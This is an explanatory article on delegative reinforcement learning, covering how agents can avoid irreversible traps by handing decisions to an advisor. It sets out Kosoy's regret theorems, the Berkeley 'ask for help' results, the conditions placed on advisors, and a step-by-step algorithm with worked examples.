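# Delegative reinforcement learning: avoiding irreversible mistakes by handing decisions to an advisor

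## Irreversible mistakes and why trial and error cannot avoid them

Delegative reinforcement learning is a theory of learning agents that can hand individual decisions to an outside advisor. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Most mathematical guarantees in that field hold only where the agent can recover from every mistake. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, named the approach and proved its first theorems between 2017 and 2019. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on a closely related theory since 2024. Kosoy's main result is that an agent with a suitable advisor can come close to the best possible long-run reward while delegating less and less often, even where some mistakes are permanent.

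### States, actions and regret

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) introduces the problem with a small example. An agent starts in state s₁, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step. Action a keeps the agent there. Action b moves it to state s₂, where the reward is 0 and no action leads out.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Earlier history doesn't affect the transition, and in the example every transition is certain. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state and what the agent has seen so far. The best policy here is to always take action a.

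Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards. One way is to add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, T. Another is to let the process run forever and add up the rewards after multiplying the reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The horizon is the number of steps that matter. It is T in the first case and about 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights, in the second, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps and γ = 0.9999 gives one of about 10,000.

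Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent, with both starting from the same state. Kosoy's reference is the best policy for the environment, while the Berkeley papers use the advisor's own policy, which may be worse. An initially ignorant learner will nearly always have some regret, so theorists ask only that it be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the horizon T and the average loss per step goes to zero as T increases. For instance, a regret of √T is 100 over 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step, and 1,000 over a million steps, an average of 0.001.

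Trial and error can meet this standard when each mistake does little harm. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts can try each one many times, settle on the one with the best average, and keep sampling the others less and less often. Each bad pull loses at most one step's reward.

Action b is different because trying it once loses all future reward. State s₂ is a trap, meaning that the agent can never recover the lost long-run value, whatever it does next. Many errors are not traps. If a third action led to ten steps of repairs before returning the agent to s₁, the agent would lose ten rewards however long the horizon, so its average loss per step would still approach zero as the horizon grew. An environment is irreversible if it is never reset and has states that the agent cannot leave or cannot return to. Random exploration does badly in such environments. An agent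 that picks an action at random on 1 per cent of its steps has about a 1 in 200 chance of taking b at each step, so after 1,000 steps the probability that it is in s₂ is 99.3 per cent.

### Two environments that no learner can tell apart in time

An agent that knew b was harmful would avoid it. But suppose there is a second possible environment with the actions swapped, so that b keeps the agent in s₁ and a leads to s₂. Kosoy claims that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

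The proof depends only on the agent's first action. Before acting, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the environments, so it takes action a with the same probability p in both. In the first environment, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1−p and loses the remaining T−1 rewards, so its expected regret is at least (1−p)(T−1). In the second, the same reasoning gives at least p(T−1). These two bounds add up to T−1, so the larger is at least (T−1)/2 for any p.

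This argument does not depend on the agent's computing power or learning rule. The agent learns which environment it is in from the first step, but if it guessed wrong, it can no longer use that information. A strong prior only shifts the loss from one environment to the other. With p = 0.99, the agent does well in the first environment but loses 99 per cent of the available reward in the second.

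Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a close variant the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that refuses to try anything new can also incur linear regret. If the familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the untried one would lead to a reward of 1 per step forever, rather than 0, the agent loses 0.5 per step by never trying it.

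### Three ways out

Most guarantees in the field avoid the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Commonly, they assume that from any state some policy can bring the agent to any other, which rules out s₂ by definition. The agent then loses at most the time needed to get back, and the slot-machine reasoning applies again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes such an environment as containing no real danger.

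Other guarantees allow the agent to enter a trap but limit how much this affects its measured performance. In episodic learning, someone returns the agent to its initial state at regular intervals, so a trap can reduce its reward only for the rest of one episode. A related method leaves the agent in its current state and compares it, at each moment, with the best policy from that point on. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, uses this comparison to define asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues remark that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". For example, an agent that takes b on its first step is optimal by this measure from the second step onwards, because the best policy in s₂ also earns 0.

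They also proved that agents built to this standard tend to end up in traps. Their theorem covers agents that, in every computable environment, converge to behaviour that is optimal from their current position. It assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. Under those conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out an environment in which an untried course of action earns more reward. Kosoy's example falls outside the theorem only because s₁ already gives the maximum reward. If that reward were 0.9, the agent would be certain to take b eventually.

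A surgical robot shows why neither approach is good enough. If a patient dies during surgery, nothing the robot does later can make up for it, so the assumption that errors are recoverable is false. One could treat each operation as a separate episode, since the robot starts again with each new patient. A theorem could then be proved, but it would only bound how often patients die, which means accepting their deaths as part of training. Judging the robot only by what is still achievable from its current state is even worse, because no surgeon could do better with a patient who has already died, and the robot would therefore be rated as flawless after the death.

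Practising in a simulator helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and Kosoy is concerned with tasks for which it is not accurate enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations once it leaves the laboratory, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in such situations.

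The remaining option is to give the agent outside knowledge. The two-environment argument no longer applies once the agent has some evidence, before its first action, about which action is safe. Designers can write such knowledge down, for example as an exact list of forbidden actions or as a policy known to be safe. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can already perform, the knowledge exists and the difficulty is transferring it. Much of it is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise, which is a reason to keep a person in the loop rather than relying on a written specification.

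In the example, delegating once is enough. The agent lets an advisor who knows the environment choose and take the first action, sees that the advisor took a, concludes that a is safe, and continues alone with no regret. But if the advisor is as ignorant as the agent, the argument about p applies to the two of them together. Kosoy's first post on the subject, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concludes more generally that prior knowledge about the world limits the reward anyone can guarantee.

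### One policy for all time, or one for each horizon

Kosoy's theorems on delegating agents give guarantees for a family of policies, one for each value of γ, rather than for a single policy whose average regret shrinks the longer it runs. She calls a set of environments learnable if some such family has an average regret that goes to zero in every environment of the set as γ approaches 1.

Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly may need a different policy for each horizon to achieve sublinear regret. Suppose that waiting gives no reward, and that an agent that stops waiting after n steps receives a reward of 1 per step for the next n steps and nothing afterwards. With a horizon of T, the best plan is to stop waiting at T/2, for a total reward of T/2. The family of policies that stop waiting at half the horizon therefore has no regret. But no single policy has sublinear regret,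 because one that stops waiting at a fixed time n receives at most n, which is negligible compared with T/2 when T is large, and one that waits forever receives nothing.

This conflict cannot arise in the finite Markov decision processes of the 2019 paper, because one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The learner still depends on the horizon, because its designer must set its thresholds according to γ. The Berkeley algorithms likewise take the horizon T as an input. Plaut and colleagues note that this requirement can be removed from the algorithms they build on with the doubling trick, a standard method that runs the algorithm for a short horizon and then repeatedly restarts it with a horizon twice as long.

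The doubling trick works for regret that only has to grow slowly, but not for the probability that a catastrophe has already occurred, which can never fall while the same agent keeps running. That probability can go to zero only across a family of agents, where each agent with a longer horizon is more careful from the start. The designer must therefore fix the horizon in advance, and the theorem does not cover an agent left running far beyond it.

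The papers also measure regret on two scales. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1−γ, so every policy's value, and therefore the regret, lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying this normalized regret by the horizon, H = 1/(1−γ), gives the total regret in units of one step's reward. Total regret that is sublinear in H corresponds to normalized regret that goes to zero. The table uses H for the horizon and omits constant factors.

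| Case | Normalized regret | Total regret | Total at H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin between a and b | about 1/2 | H/2 | about 5,000 |
| Kosoy's bound for delegative reinforcement learning | (1−γ)^(1/4) | H^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Her earlier bound, with a stronger assumption about the advisor | (1−γ)^(1/3) | H^(2/3) | about 464 |

The exponents show only how fast the average loss shrinks as the horizon grows. For the bound in the middle row, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. The constants also matter in practice, and they can be large.

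### From "ask for help" to regret bounds

The protocol predates the theory. Jeffery Clouse introduced an "ask for help" method in work that later papers cite as Clouse (1997); his University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, is Clouse (1996). According to García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, Clouse's learner either spread its requests evenly over training or asked when its estimates of the available actions' long-run values were close together. The second rule works poorly in mazes, where nearly all actions have similar values. It also detects indecision rather than danger, so an agent that is confidently wrong about b would never ask.

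Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for this setting. In her first post, only the advisor saw the rewards, and it had to favour the best action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) considerably weakened that requirement for agents that observe their own rewards. Further posts in late 2017 and 2018 dealt with dangers that the advisor cannot remove alone and placed the work in a wider research agenda. The 2019 paper, written for an ICLR workshop on safe machine learning, gives the cleanest statement of the basic theorem. It omits the results on tampering with rewards and on mitigating catastrophes, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Kosoy was a research associate.

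Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their colleagues at Berkeley took up the problem in 2024. They objected that Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of possible environments and a finite set of states, whereas an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their first paper guaranteed only that the agent would avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its advisor. Their 2025 paper extended the guarantee to reward, while allowing an infinite set of states and requiring no list of environments.

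## Deciding what to require of the advisor

A completely ignorant advisor cannot help the agent, and if the advisor were perfect, the agent would only need to imitate it. Theorems about delegation therefore assume an advisor somewhere in between, and they differ in which mistakes the advisor can make.

### An advisor whose likeliest action is the best one

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the setting of Kosoy's first post, the advisor knows both the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and what happened next, but never a reward, so it has to infer what is valuable from what the advisor does.

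For this to work, the advisor's choices must reflect the value of the actions. Let V be the best normalized value attainable from the current situation, and Q(a) the best value attainable after taking action a, so that V − Q(a) is what a gives up. Kosoy requires that, for every action a,

probability of a ≤ exp(−β · (V − Q(a))) × probability of the likeliest action.

The number β measures how rational the advisor is. The inequality makes any action that gives up value less likely than the advisor's most likely action, so the most likely action must be optimal. The advisor can still take other actions, but the more value they give up, the rarer they must be. Kosoy's theorem requires β to grow faster than H^(2/3), where H is the horizon.

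Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, asked in the comments how such an advisor could keep the agent safe. This advisor is a soft maximizer, which favours better actions but may give every action some probability, including one that leads into a trap. Kosoy replied that the probability of a trap is positive at any horizon but goes to zero as the horizon grows, because β grows too.

Her example has three actions. The trap action leads to a state with no reward ever again, the idle action gives a reward of 0, and the good action gives a reward of 1. The idle and good actions both leave the state unchanged. If H = 10,000, the edge of what the theorem allows is β = H^(2/3), or about 464. At that value, the trap action has a probability of at most about e^(−464), which is less than 10^(−200), because it gives up nearly all the value. The idle action gives up only one step's reward, or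 1/10,000 of the total, so the good action need only be about 1.05 times as likely as the idle one. The advisor could therefore avoid the trap almost perfectly and still waste nearly half its time, taking the good action 51 per cent of the time and the idle one 49 per cent.

Kosoy then considers the six environments given by the possible assignments of the three roles to the three actions. An agent that doesn't know which of the six it is in delegates for about H^(2/3) steps, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action forever. The advisor's preference for the good action over the idle one is about H^(−1/3), and the random error in a frequency after n observations is about 1/√n, so the preference becomes detectable once n reaches about H^(2/3). The agent gets nearly all the available reward, while the advisor alone would get little more than half. All the delegation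 happens at the beginning only because these environments have a single state outside the trap.

Another comment in the thread objected that any positive probability of falling into a trap implies linear regret. Kosoy agreed that this holds for one fixed policy, which loses at least about pH if it enters a trap with probability p. Her theorem concerns a family of policies, and pH is sublinear if p shrinks as the horizon H grows. But the advisor's policy also belongs to such a family, so the advisor must become more careful as the horizon gets longer. This is a strange requirement for a human advisor, since a surgeon, for example, doesn't make fewer errors because a designer chose a longer horizon.

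The condition has to be strong because the agent cannot see rewards. Suppose two environments differ only in which of two safe actions gives the reward, and the advisor chooses between those actions by tossing a coin in both. Everything the agent can observe then has the same distribution in both environments, so the agent could not learn which action is better by delegating, however often it did so. An agent that could see the rewards could find out by trying each action a few times.

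### An advisor that is merely sane

In October 2017, Kosoy let the agent observe its own rewards and restricted the environment to a finite Markov decision process. In this setting the advisor must avoid traps and must sometimes take the best action, but it no longer has to favour that action.

The exact definition uses the limit of very long horizons. For each state s, let V⁰(s) be the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the best normalized value attainable from s. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the same limit when the agent starts by taking action a. An action preserves long-run value if Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s). It is long-run optimal if it is the best action for every γ close enough to 1. In the 2019 paper, Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane, for some ε between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold in every state:

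- **Safety:** the advisor takes only actions that preserve long-run value.
- **Competence:** there is a long-run optimal action that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε.

In the example from the previous section, let c be the third action, which leads to ten steps of repairs before returning to s₁. Both a and c preserve long-run value, but only a is optimal. An advisor that takes c 90 per cent of the time and a the other 10 per cent is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. On average it spends nine steps on repairs for every step in s₁, so it earns a tenth of the available reward.

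The safety condition is much stricter. It forbids any permanent loss, however small, so an action that lowered the reward from 1 to 0.99 forever would violate it. It does allow unavoidable risks, because it compares an action's expected value, Q⁰, with that of the best available action. A sane surgeon may perform an operation with a 1 per cent risk of death if no safer one is possible, but never chooses an otherwise equivalent operation with a 2 per cent risk. The condition also applies in every state, including states that the advisor has never encountered and that only the agent's actions would bring about.

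An agent that sees rewards can compare safe actions by trying them, but it cannot safely find out by trial which actions are safe. The two conditions on the advisor address this. One is that the advisor never endangers long-run value, so any action it might take is safe to try. The other, competence, ensures that the best action is among these. Without the competence condition, the agent could be limited forever to safe but poor actions.

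Competence requires the advisor to take the optimal action with probability above a fixed ε, not just above zero, so that the agent can learn from the actions the advisor doesn't take. If ε is 0.05, the chance that the advisor never takes the optimal action in 100 delegations from the same state is at most 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. If ε were 0.0001, the agent would learn almost nothing from 100 delegations in which the advisor never took a given action.

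Kosoy has noted that the competence condition could be weaker still. It could require only that the advisor have a small probability of taking some "good enough" action in each state. The theorem would then compare the agent with the best policy made up of good enough actions. The 2017 definition was slightly looser than the later one because it accepted an action whose normalized loss was of order (1−γ)², which is negligible even compared with one step's reward.

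Always delegating to an ε-sane advisor can be a bad policy. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, the row of slot machines from the previous section. No pull does lasting harm, so every action satisfies the safety condition, and an advisor that picks a machine at random is ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of machines. Suppose one of ten machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. The random advisor earns 0.1 per step on average, so over 10,000 steps an agent that always delegates earns about 9,000 less than one that always picks the best machine. The theorem would therefore be a substantial result even without a limit on the number of delegations. An agent that always delegates also gives up much of the reward in the inverse setting, and Kosoy says her proof is easy to adapt if each delegation also carries an explicit penalty.

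The weaker requirement applies to a narrower range of environments. The first post covered environments in which the next observation could depend on the entire history. Kosoy later found a counterexample showing that a merely sane advisor is not enough in environments this general. One possible fix is to forbid the advisor from incurring small losses far in the future, but she suspected this would be too strict to be useful.

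Even for finite processes, the condition is hard for people to meet. Kosoy also defined a local version, which lets the advisor fail in corrupt states, where neither its advice nor the reward signal can be trusted. She called this version "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe without help. She later let the advisor lose long-run value slowly in states of impending danger, so that the agent could handle threats the advisor cannot remove.

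### A model of the advisor inside every hypothesis

The agent must also be able to interpret the advisor's behaviour. In the 2019 theorem, Kosoy gives the agent a list of N hypotheses, each consisting of a transition rule and an advisor policy. In each hypothesis, the advisor policy must be ε-sane for that hypothesis's environment. Each state has the same reward in every hypothesis, so the agent knows the rewards but is uncertain about where actions lead and how the advisor behaves.

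This pairing makes the advisor's actions evidence about the world, so a single delegation was enough in the two-environment problem. If the agent had only a list of environments, with no statement about the advisor, it would have no reason to prefer one environment to the other after seeing the advisor take action a.

It also lets the agent generalize. The agent only needs to be confident, given the hypotheses that remain plausible, that the advisor could take an action in the current state, even if it has never seen the advisor do so. Kosoy's bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

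The price is realizability for the pair as a whole. The true environment must be on the list together with the true advisor policy, including its probabilities. It is easy to overlook how much can go wrong if only the advisor's half is false. Add a fourth action d to the example, which causes a harmless delay just as c does, and suppose the advisor actually takes a 2 per cent of the time and c and d 49 per cent each. This advisor is 0.01-sane and never enters a trap. The agent has two hypotheses:

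| | Safe and best action | Trap | How often the advisor takes each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | a | b | a 2%, c 49%, d 49% |
| Hypothesis 1 | a | b | a 2%, c 88%, d 10% |
| Hypothesis 2 | b | a | b 2%, c 49%, d 49% |

Hypothesis 1 is right about the environment but wrong about how the advisor divides its time between two harmless delays. Hypothesis 2 is wrong about the only thing that matters, whether b is safe. There is a 67 per cent chance that a doesn't appear in the first 20 delegations. If c and d then appear ten times each, the evidence favours hypothesis 2 by about 23,000 to 1. An agent that discards very improbable hypotheses drops hypothesis 1, concludes that b is both safe and best, and takes it, entering the trap. The agent fails because its model of the advisor's harmless habits was wrong, even though the advisor made no dangerous mistake and gave no misleading advice.

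Listing more hypotheses reduces the danger, but each pattern of advisor behaviour counts as a separate hypothesis, even when the environment is the same. With ten candidate environments and 100 candidate advisor policies for each, the agent has to consider 1,000 pairs. A designer usually knows much less about exactly how often a person makes each choice than about the machine the person is operating.

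At least in the inverse setting, the advisor does not need to know the true environment. Kosoy's first post has a corollary about an advisor that has only beliefs about the environment and acts nearly rationally on them. Those beliefs must be calibrated under the agent's prior, so when the advisor gives an environment a 30 per cent chance, the agent does too. The agent's expected reward, judged by the advisor's beliefs, then comes close to the highest that any policy could achieve. As far as the advisor can judge, building such an agent is therefore about as good as any other plan, though a disaster that the advisor considered unlikely could still happen. Kosoy thought the same idea would be hard to express for finite Markov decision processes, because uncertainty about which process one is in is not itself a finite Markov decision process.

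### An advisor to match rather than surpass

The Berkeley papers drop both the safety and the competence conditions. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues assume that the advisor follows a fixed deterministic policy, so it always gives the same answer in the same state. The agent can query the advisor to see which action it would take, and then choose its own. The agent also knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's. For example, it might know that a doctor operates whenever a measurement exceeds some threshold, without knowing the threshold. This is again a realizability assumption, but only about the advisor. Plaut and colleagues call knowledge of the policy class a standard but limiting assumption.

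The advisor's policy need not be good, because the agent only aims to match it. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an advisor that chooses the action leading to low reward forever satisfies every assumption about its policy, and an agent that follows it has zero regret. Similarly, if the advisor is a hospital doctor whose policy leads to disaster in 3 per cent of cases, the theorem allows the agent's policy to do so in about 3 per cent as well.

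These agents also never observe rewards. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues interpret the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and point out that in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Their algorithm doesn't use payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies their assumptions, and a designer doesn't have to write one down. But an agent without rewards has no evidence that any action is better than the advisor's. It also needs another way to decide when the advisor's past answers apply to a new state. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that an action the advisor takes in one state is nearly as good in similar states.

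Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that Kosoy's agent can outperform a suboptimal advisor, which their own agent is not designed to do. The table compares the three sets of requirements.

| Requirement | Who sees the reward | What the advisor may get wrong | Can the agent surpass the advisor? | What the agent must already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest action is optimal (Kosoy, inverse setting) | Only the advisor | Any choice, but costlier mistakes must be exponentially rarer | Yes, it approaches the best policy | A list of environments, rewards and advisor policies that includes the true combination |
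| ε-sane (Kosoy) | The agent | Recoverable choices, nearly all the time; never a trap | Yes, it approaches the best policy | A finite list of environments and advisor policies that includes the true pair |
| Fixed policy from a known class (Berkeley) | Not the agent | Anything, including traps, if similar states allow similar actions | Not guaranteed | A policy class that includes the advisor's policy |

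The requirements on the advisor's judgement become weaker from top to bottom, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the next. The inverse setting tolerates a tiny chance of a trap, which ε-sanity does not. The random advisor in the bandit example is ε-sane but doesn't fit the Berkeley model. A deterministic advisor always takes the same action in a given state, so it can be ε-sane only if that action is always long-run optimal. A consistently mediocre doctor may fit the Berkeley model without being ε-sane. Only optimal advisors satisfy both ε-sanity and the Berkeley model.

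### When "never" means "almost never"

Real advisors make mistakes, but ε-sanity requires the probability of a fatal one to be exactly zero. Kosoy's paper doesn't analyse what happens if that probability is merely small. Suppose the advisor has a 0.0001 probability of making a fatal mistake, by entering a trap, each time the agent delegates. Over 1,000 delegations, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. Over 10,000 delegations, it is 63 per cent. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 delegations, the probability per delegation must be about ten times lower, or roughly 0.00001. Delegating less often also reduces the risk, so asking for help whenever the agent is in doubt isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

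Slips also undermine the agent's own judgement of safety, which can do far more damage. Kosoy's agent takes an action on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers possible gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action. This test is sound for an ε-sane advisor, because the true hypothesis gives every dangerous action a probability of zero, so no dangerous action can pass while the agent still considers that hypothesis possible. But if every hypothesis allows for slips, every action has a positive probability and therefore passes.

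The two-environment problem shows how bad this can be. Suppose that under each hypothesis the advisor takes the safe action with probability 0.9999 and the dangerous one with probability 0.0001. The agent picks one of the two hypotheses at random and finds the best action under it. Under both hypotheses, the advisor might take that action, so the agent takes it without delegating. Half the time the agent has picked the wrong hypothesis and falls into the trap, even though the advisor would make that mistake only once in 10,000 decisions.

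In an online discussion, Kosoy confirmed that her theorem doesn't limit the agent's chance of entering a trap if the advisor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of entering it. She added that the result extends easily to an advisor that takes unsafe actions with probability at most δ, provided δ is much smaller than ε. A natural way to do this is to replace "positive probability" in the agent's test with a threshold between δ and ε. In the example, a threshold of 0.01 makes the agent delegate on its first step, because each hypothesis assigns a probability below 0.01 to the advisor taking the action that is best under the other. The agent then almost certainly sees the advisor take the safe action, which makes the odds 9,999 to 1 in favour of the right hypothesis.

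The repair requires the designer to know something about how often the advisor errs. Kosoy said that the best bound requires knowing both δ and ε. A designer who knows neither can assume values that shrink as the horizon grows, so that they are eventually correct, but then knows only that the regret will vanish in the limit, not how large it is at any particular horizon. δ is also hard to measure for a human advisor. An advisor with an error rate of 0.0001 has a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions without a fatal error, so an advisor with that record could easily have a rate that high.

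*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also bases its rule on what a person might do, and proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In Kosoy's original test, the advisor "might" do anything that it has a probability above zero of doing, which is why a tiny error rate has such a large effect.

In the Berkeley model, the effect of an advisor's error depends on where it comes from. If the advisor's fixed policy is dangerous in some states, the advisor performs worse and the agent is held to a lower standard. But if a tired advisor departs from its policy, its answer is no longer a fixed function of the state, and the theorem doesn't apply.

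## Running the learner: when to act and when to delegate

The agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper combines posterior sampling, an established way of exploring, with a safety test. The agent uses posterior sampling to pick a hypothesis for the next T steps. At each step, it uses the safety test to decide whether to take the best action under that hypothesis or delegate to the advisor.

### Posterior sampling

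An agent with several hypotheses can assign each one a probability and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also needs a way to choose actions while it is uncertain. Always acting on the most likely hypothesis can stop it from learning. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 per pull, and the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a second machine pays nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it pays 1. Because the most likely hypothesis is that the second machine pays nothing, the agent pulls the first one forever and never finds out what the second one pays.

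Posterior sampling draws a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the agent's belief in it. The agent follows for a while the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis, then draws again using its updated beliefs. In the example, it takes five draws on average before the agent tries the second machine, and a single pull then shows which hypothesis is true.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, trace posterior sampling to 1933 and its use in reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Strens. They point out that the method needs less computation than many of its rivals because the agent only has to find the best policy for one model at a time. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, adapted it to agents based on language models. These agents explore efficiently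 even in hard word games such as Wordle, according to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026).

Osband and colleagues proved their regret bound for episodes that return the agent to a starting state. Posterior sampling does not protect against traps. In the two-environment problem, it draws the wrong environment half the time and then enters the trap on its first step.

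### The algorithm step by step

Kosoy's agent starts with a list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. For each hypothesis and each state, it chooses in advance a long-run optimal action that the advisor would take with probability above ε. Such an action exists because the advisor is ε-sane under every hypothesis. The designer sets the interval length T and a threshold η. When the agent's belief in a hypothesis falls below η, the agent discards the hypothesis by setting that belief to zero. Hypotheses with belief above zero are called surviving.

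```
give each of the N hypotheses a belief of 1/N
repeat forever:
    draw a hypothesis h at random according to the beliefs
    repeat T times:
        if h still survives:
            let x be the best action under h in the current state
            if every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor
               a positive probability of taking x here:
                take x
            otherwise:
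                delegate
        otherwise:
            if any action passes the same test:
                take one that does
            otherwise:
                delegate
        observe the new state and, after delegating, the advisor's action
        multiply each belief by the probability of this observation
        rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1
        set every belief below η to 0 and rescale again
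```

If the agent acted by itself, the probability of the observation is the probability of the new state. If it delegated, the probability of the observation is the probability that the advisor would take the observed action times the probability of the new state. For example, if a hypothesis gives the advisor's action a probability of 0.9 and the resulting state a probability of 0.5, the agent multiplies its belief in that hypothesis by 0.45. Rewards don't affect the update because each state has the same reward under every hypothesis.

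Sometimes the agent discards the hypothesis it is acting on before the interval ends, which leaves it without a plan until the next draw. Until then, it takes any action that passes the safety test, regardless of reward, and delegates if none passes.

### Consulting a model of the advisor

The agent can run the safety test without consulting the advisor. Kosoy stresses that the algorithm only examines what each hypothesis implies about the advisor's behaviour, which the agent can compute.

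The agent needs to know whether the advisor might take action x, and a hypothesis gives the probability of this directly. Asking the real advisor would be a poor substitute. In this protocol, the advisor answers by acting, so an agent that asked at every step would be delegating at every step. A single answer would also reveal too little, because if the advisor took a different action, the agent still would not know whether the advisor might have taken x.

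The agent acts on its own only if the action is safe under every hypothesis it still holds. False hypotheses can therefore make it delegate more often, but they can't make it take a dangerous action as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis.

### A worked example with three actions

Suppose there are two hypotheses and three actions. The best action gives a reward of 1, action c gives 0.5, and after either one the agent faces the same choice again. The remaining action leads into a trap with no further reward.

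| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Best; the advisor takes it 10% of the time | Trap; the advisor never takes it | Mediocre; the advisor takes it 90% of the time |
| Hypothesis 2 | Trap; the advisor never takes it | Best; the advisor takes it 10% of the time | Mediocre; the advisor takes it 90% of the time |

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and the agent starts with a belief of 1/2 in each hypothesis. If it draws hypothesis 1, it considers a, but the advisor would never take a under hypothesis 2, so the agent delegates. If it draws hypothesis 2, it considers b and also delegates, because the advisor would never take b under hypothesis 1.

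Nine times out of ten, the advisor takes c. This has probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, so the agent multiplies both beliefs by 0.9, rescales them to 1/2 each, and delegates again. One time in ten, the advisor takes a, which is impossible under hypothesis 2. The agent's belief in hypothesis 2 drops to zero, and from the next draw at the latest, the agent takes a at every step without delegating.

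Each delegation has a 10 per cent chance of settling the question, so the expected number of delegations is 1/0.1 = 10. On average, the advisor takes c in nine of them, and the agent loses 0.5 reward each time, or 4.5 in total. If the agent was acting on hypothesis 2 when the advisor took a, it has no plan for the rest of the interval, and both a and c now pass the test. With T = 10, it could then take c for up to nine more steps and lose another 4.5. Its expected reward over 10,000 steps is still more than 9,990. An agent that always delegated would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 per step, or 5,500 in total.

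Action c passes the safety test from the beginning, but the agent delegates instead of taking it. Kosoy's agent considers only the action it would want to take if the drawn hypothesis were true, and delegates when that action fails the test. This rule is essential because an agent that took the best action among those already known to be safe would take c forever, and c provides no evidence about a and b.

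### Other cautious rules on the same example

Several related methods also require agreement among models, but they use it differently. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) allow a policy only if it meets a safety limit under every model in a random sample. In the three-action example, this rule would allow only c. Their models describe the physical system rather than an advisor, and the method needs at least one policy known in advance to be safe. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot.

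*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each policy by its worst result over the most probable models of the world. This agent would value a and b at 0 and therefore prefer c, which is worth 0.5. It draws one model of the world and one of the advisor, and delegates if the advisor's value with that pair exceeds 0.5 by more than a random margin. The advisor is worth 0.55 when the two models match and almost nothing when they don't. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, an example the paper gives, the agent delegates about once every 80 steps.

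*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that only imitates its advisor. The agent's probability of taking an action itself is the lowest probability that any plausible model of the advisor assigns to that action, and it delegates with the remaining probability. In the example, these lowest probabilities are 0.9 for c and 0 for a and b, so the agent takes c itself 90 per cent of the time and delegates the other 10 per cent. Once it has seen the advisor take action a, it copies the advisor's mixture of a and c.

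| Rule | Expected delegations until the question is settled | Expected steps until then | Reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cohen and Hutter | 10 | 800 | 1 |
| Cohen and colleagues, imitation | 10 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Always delegating | 10, then one every step | 10 | 0.55 |
| Vignola and colleagues, no advisor | None | Never settled | 0.5 |

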